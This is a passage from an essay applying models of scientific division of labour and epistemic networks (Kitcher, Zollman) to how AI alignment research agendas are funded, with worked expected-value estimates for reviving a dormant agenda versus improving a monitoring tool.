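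The tenth person on A adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the first person on B adds about three percentage points. If every researcher joined the approach most likely to be sound, nobody would work on B.

According to the lecture *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), Kitcher concluded that scientists who seek fame may produce more successful science than those who seek only truth. In this example, if credit for each successful approach went at random to one of the people working on it, two of the ten would choose B because they would have fewer colleagues to compete with. Their ambition would bring the group close to the best division.

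In Kitcher's model, researchers know the odds from the start, while Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* studies researchers who learn the odds from experiments. In Zollman's example, four doctors put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both doctors get mildly discouraging results.

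After the four doctors share these results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all return to the old treatment and learn nothing more about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. In Zollman's example this happens 16% of the time. If the most hopeful doctor had seen only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at about 56% and she would have tried the new treatment again.

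Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups in which everyone saw every result settled on an answer faster but chose the worse option more often. In a version by Jonathan Weisberg, ten researchers found the better option 89% of the time when they all shared their results with each other, and 97% of the time when each shared results with only two neighbours.

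The benefit of sharing less depends heavily on how much better the better option is. Zollman's better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports that for ten researchers, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original odds, full sharing succeeded 99.12% of the time and limited sharing 100%, but full sharing took 20 rounds on average and limited sharing 1,977. If each round took a month, full sharing would take under two years and limited sharing about 165 years.

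In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) concludes that a variety of approaches helps with hard problems but not easy ones, and that preserving this variety can delay agreement. Laboratory experiments with people also found that groups sometimes search better when members see less of one another's work.

Giving up early is probably a danger for several alignment agendas, because they have few researchers and little data, and no approach is clearly best. Hiding results would be a poor remedy when time is short. It would be better to run larger experiments before drawing conclusions, since Rosenstock and colleagues found that larger batches of data reduce the problem. It would also help to pay a few people to keep working on an unpopular option.

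The model also assumes that an abandoned option produces no further evidence. But Prout's hypothesis recovered after it was abandoned, because physicists who were not trying to rescue it discovered isotopes. The same could happen to superposition, which is a claim about how networks work. It is less likely to happen to debate, which is a method that someone has to build and test.

### What is a long shot worth?

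Suppose a funder can pay ten researchers for three years, or 30 researcher-years in all. They could try to revive a dormant agenda. Their work adds a 5% chance that it will recover, and if it does, there is a 20% chance that it will be in time. This is what the formula gives for a 20-year wait and a deadline five years away. A timely recovery would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The expected benefit is

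0.05 × 0.20 × 2 = 0.02 percentage points

The same people could instead improve a monitoring tool that developers already use. This has a 50% chance of working and a 90% chance of being ready in time, but even if it did both, it would lower the risk by only 0.03 points. Its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.0135 points, so the long shot is the better choice at the same cost.

That conclusion is fragile. If the chance of being in time falls below 13.5%, the monitoring tool has the higher expected benefit. With a 20-year wait, this happens once the deadline is closer than about three years. The 5% must also include only the chance that the researchers themselves add. If half of it would exist without them, the expected benefit of their work drops to 0.01 points, which is again less than that of the monitoring tool.

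The inputs to these estimates are guesses, and an enthusiast can justify almost any agenda by assuming a larger benefit. Few researchers have published such estimates for their agendas, though Christiano has done so for ARC. Nobody has a good base rate for recovery.

A small early test can help more than arguing over the guesses. Suppose the team first spends three researcher-years on an experiment that would be passed by 90% of the agendas that would recover and 20% of the rest. The agenda has a 23.5% chance of passing, and a pass raises its chance of recovery from 5% to 19%. If the funder funds the other 27 researcher-years only after a pass, the average effort falls from 30 researcher-years to about 9.3, while the expected benefit falls only from 0.02 points to 0.018, so the expected benefit per researcher-year nearly triples.

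Funders can answer Feyerabend in practice by agreeing with researchers in advance on a test, a date and a result that would end the grant. The researchers should publish what they tried, because an agenda that fails the test might still be right, and others could return to it with a better tool.
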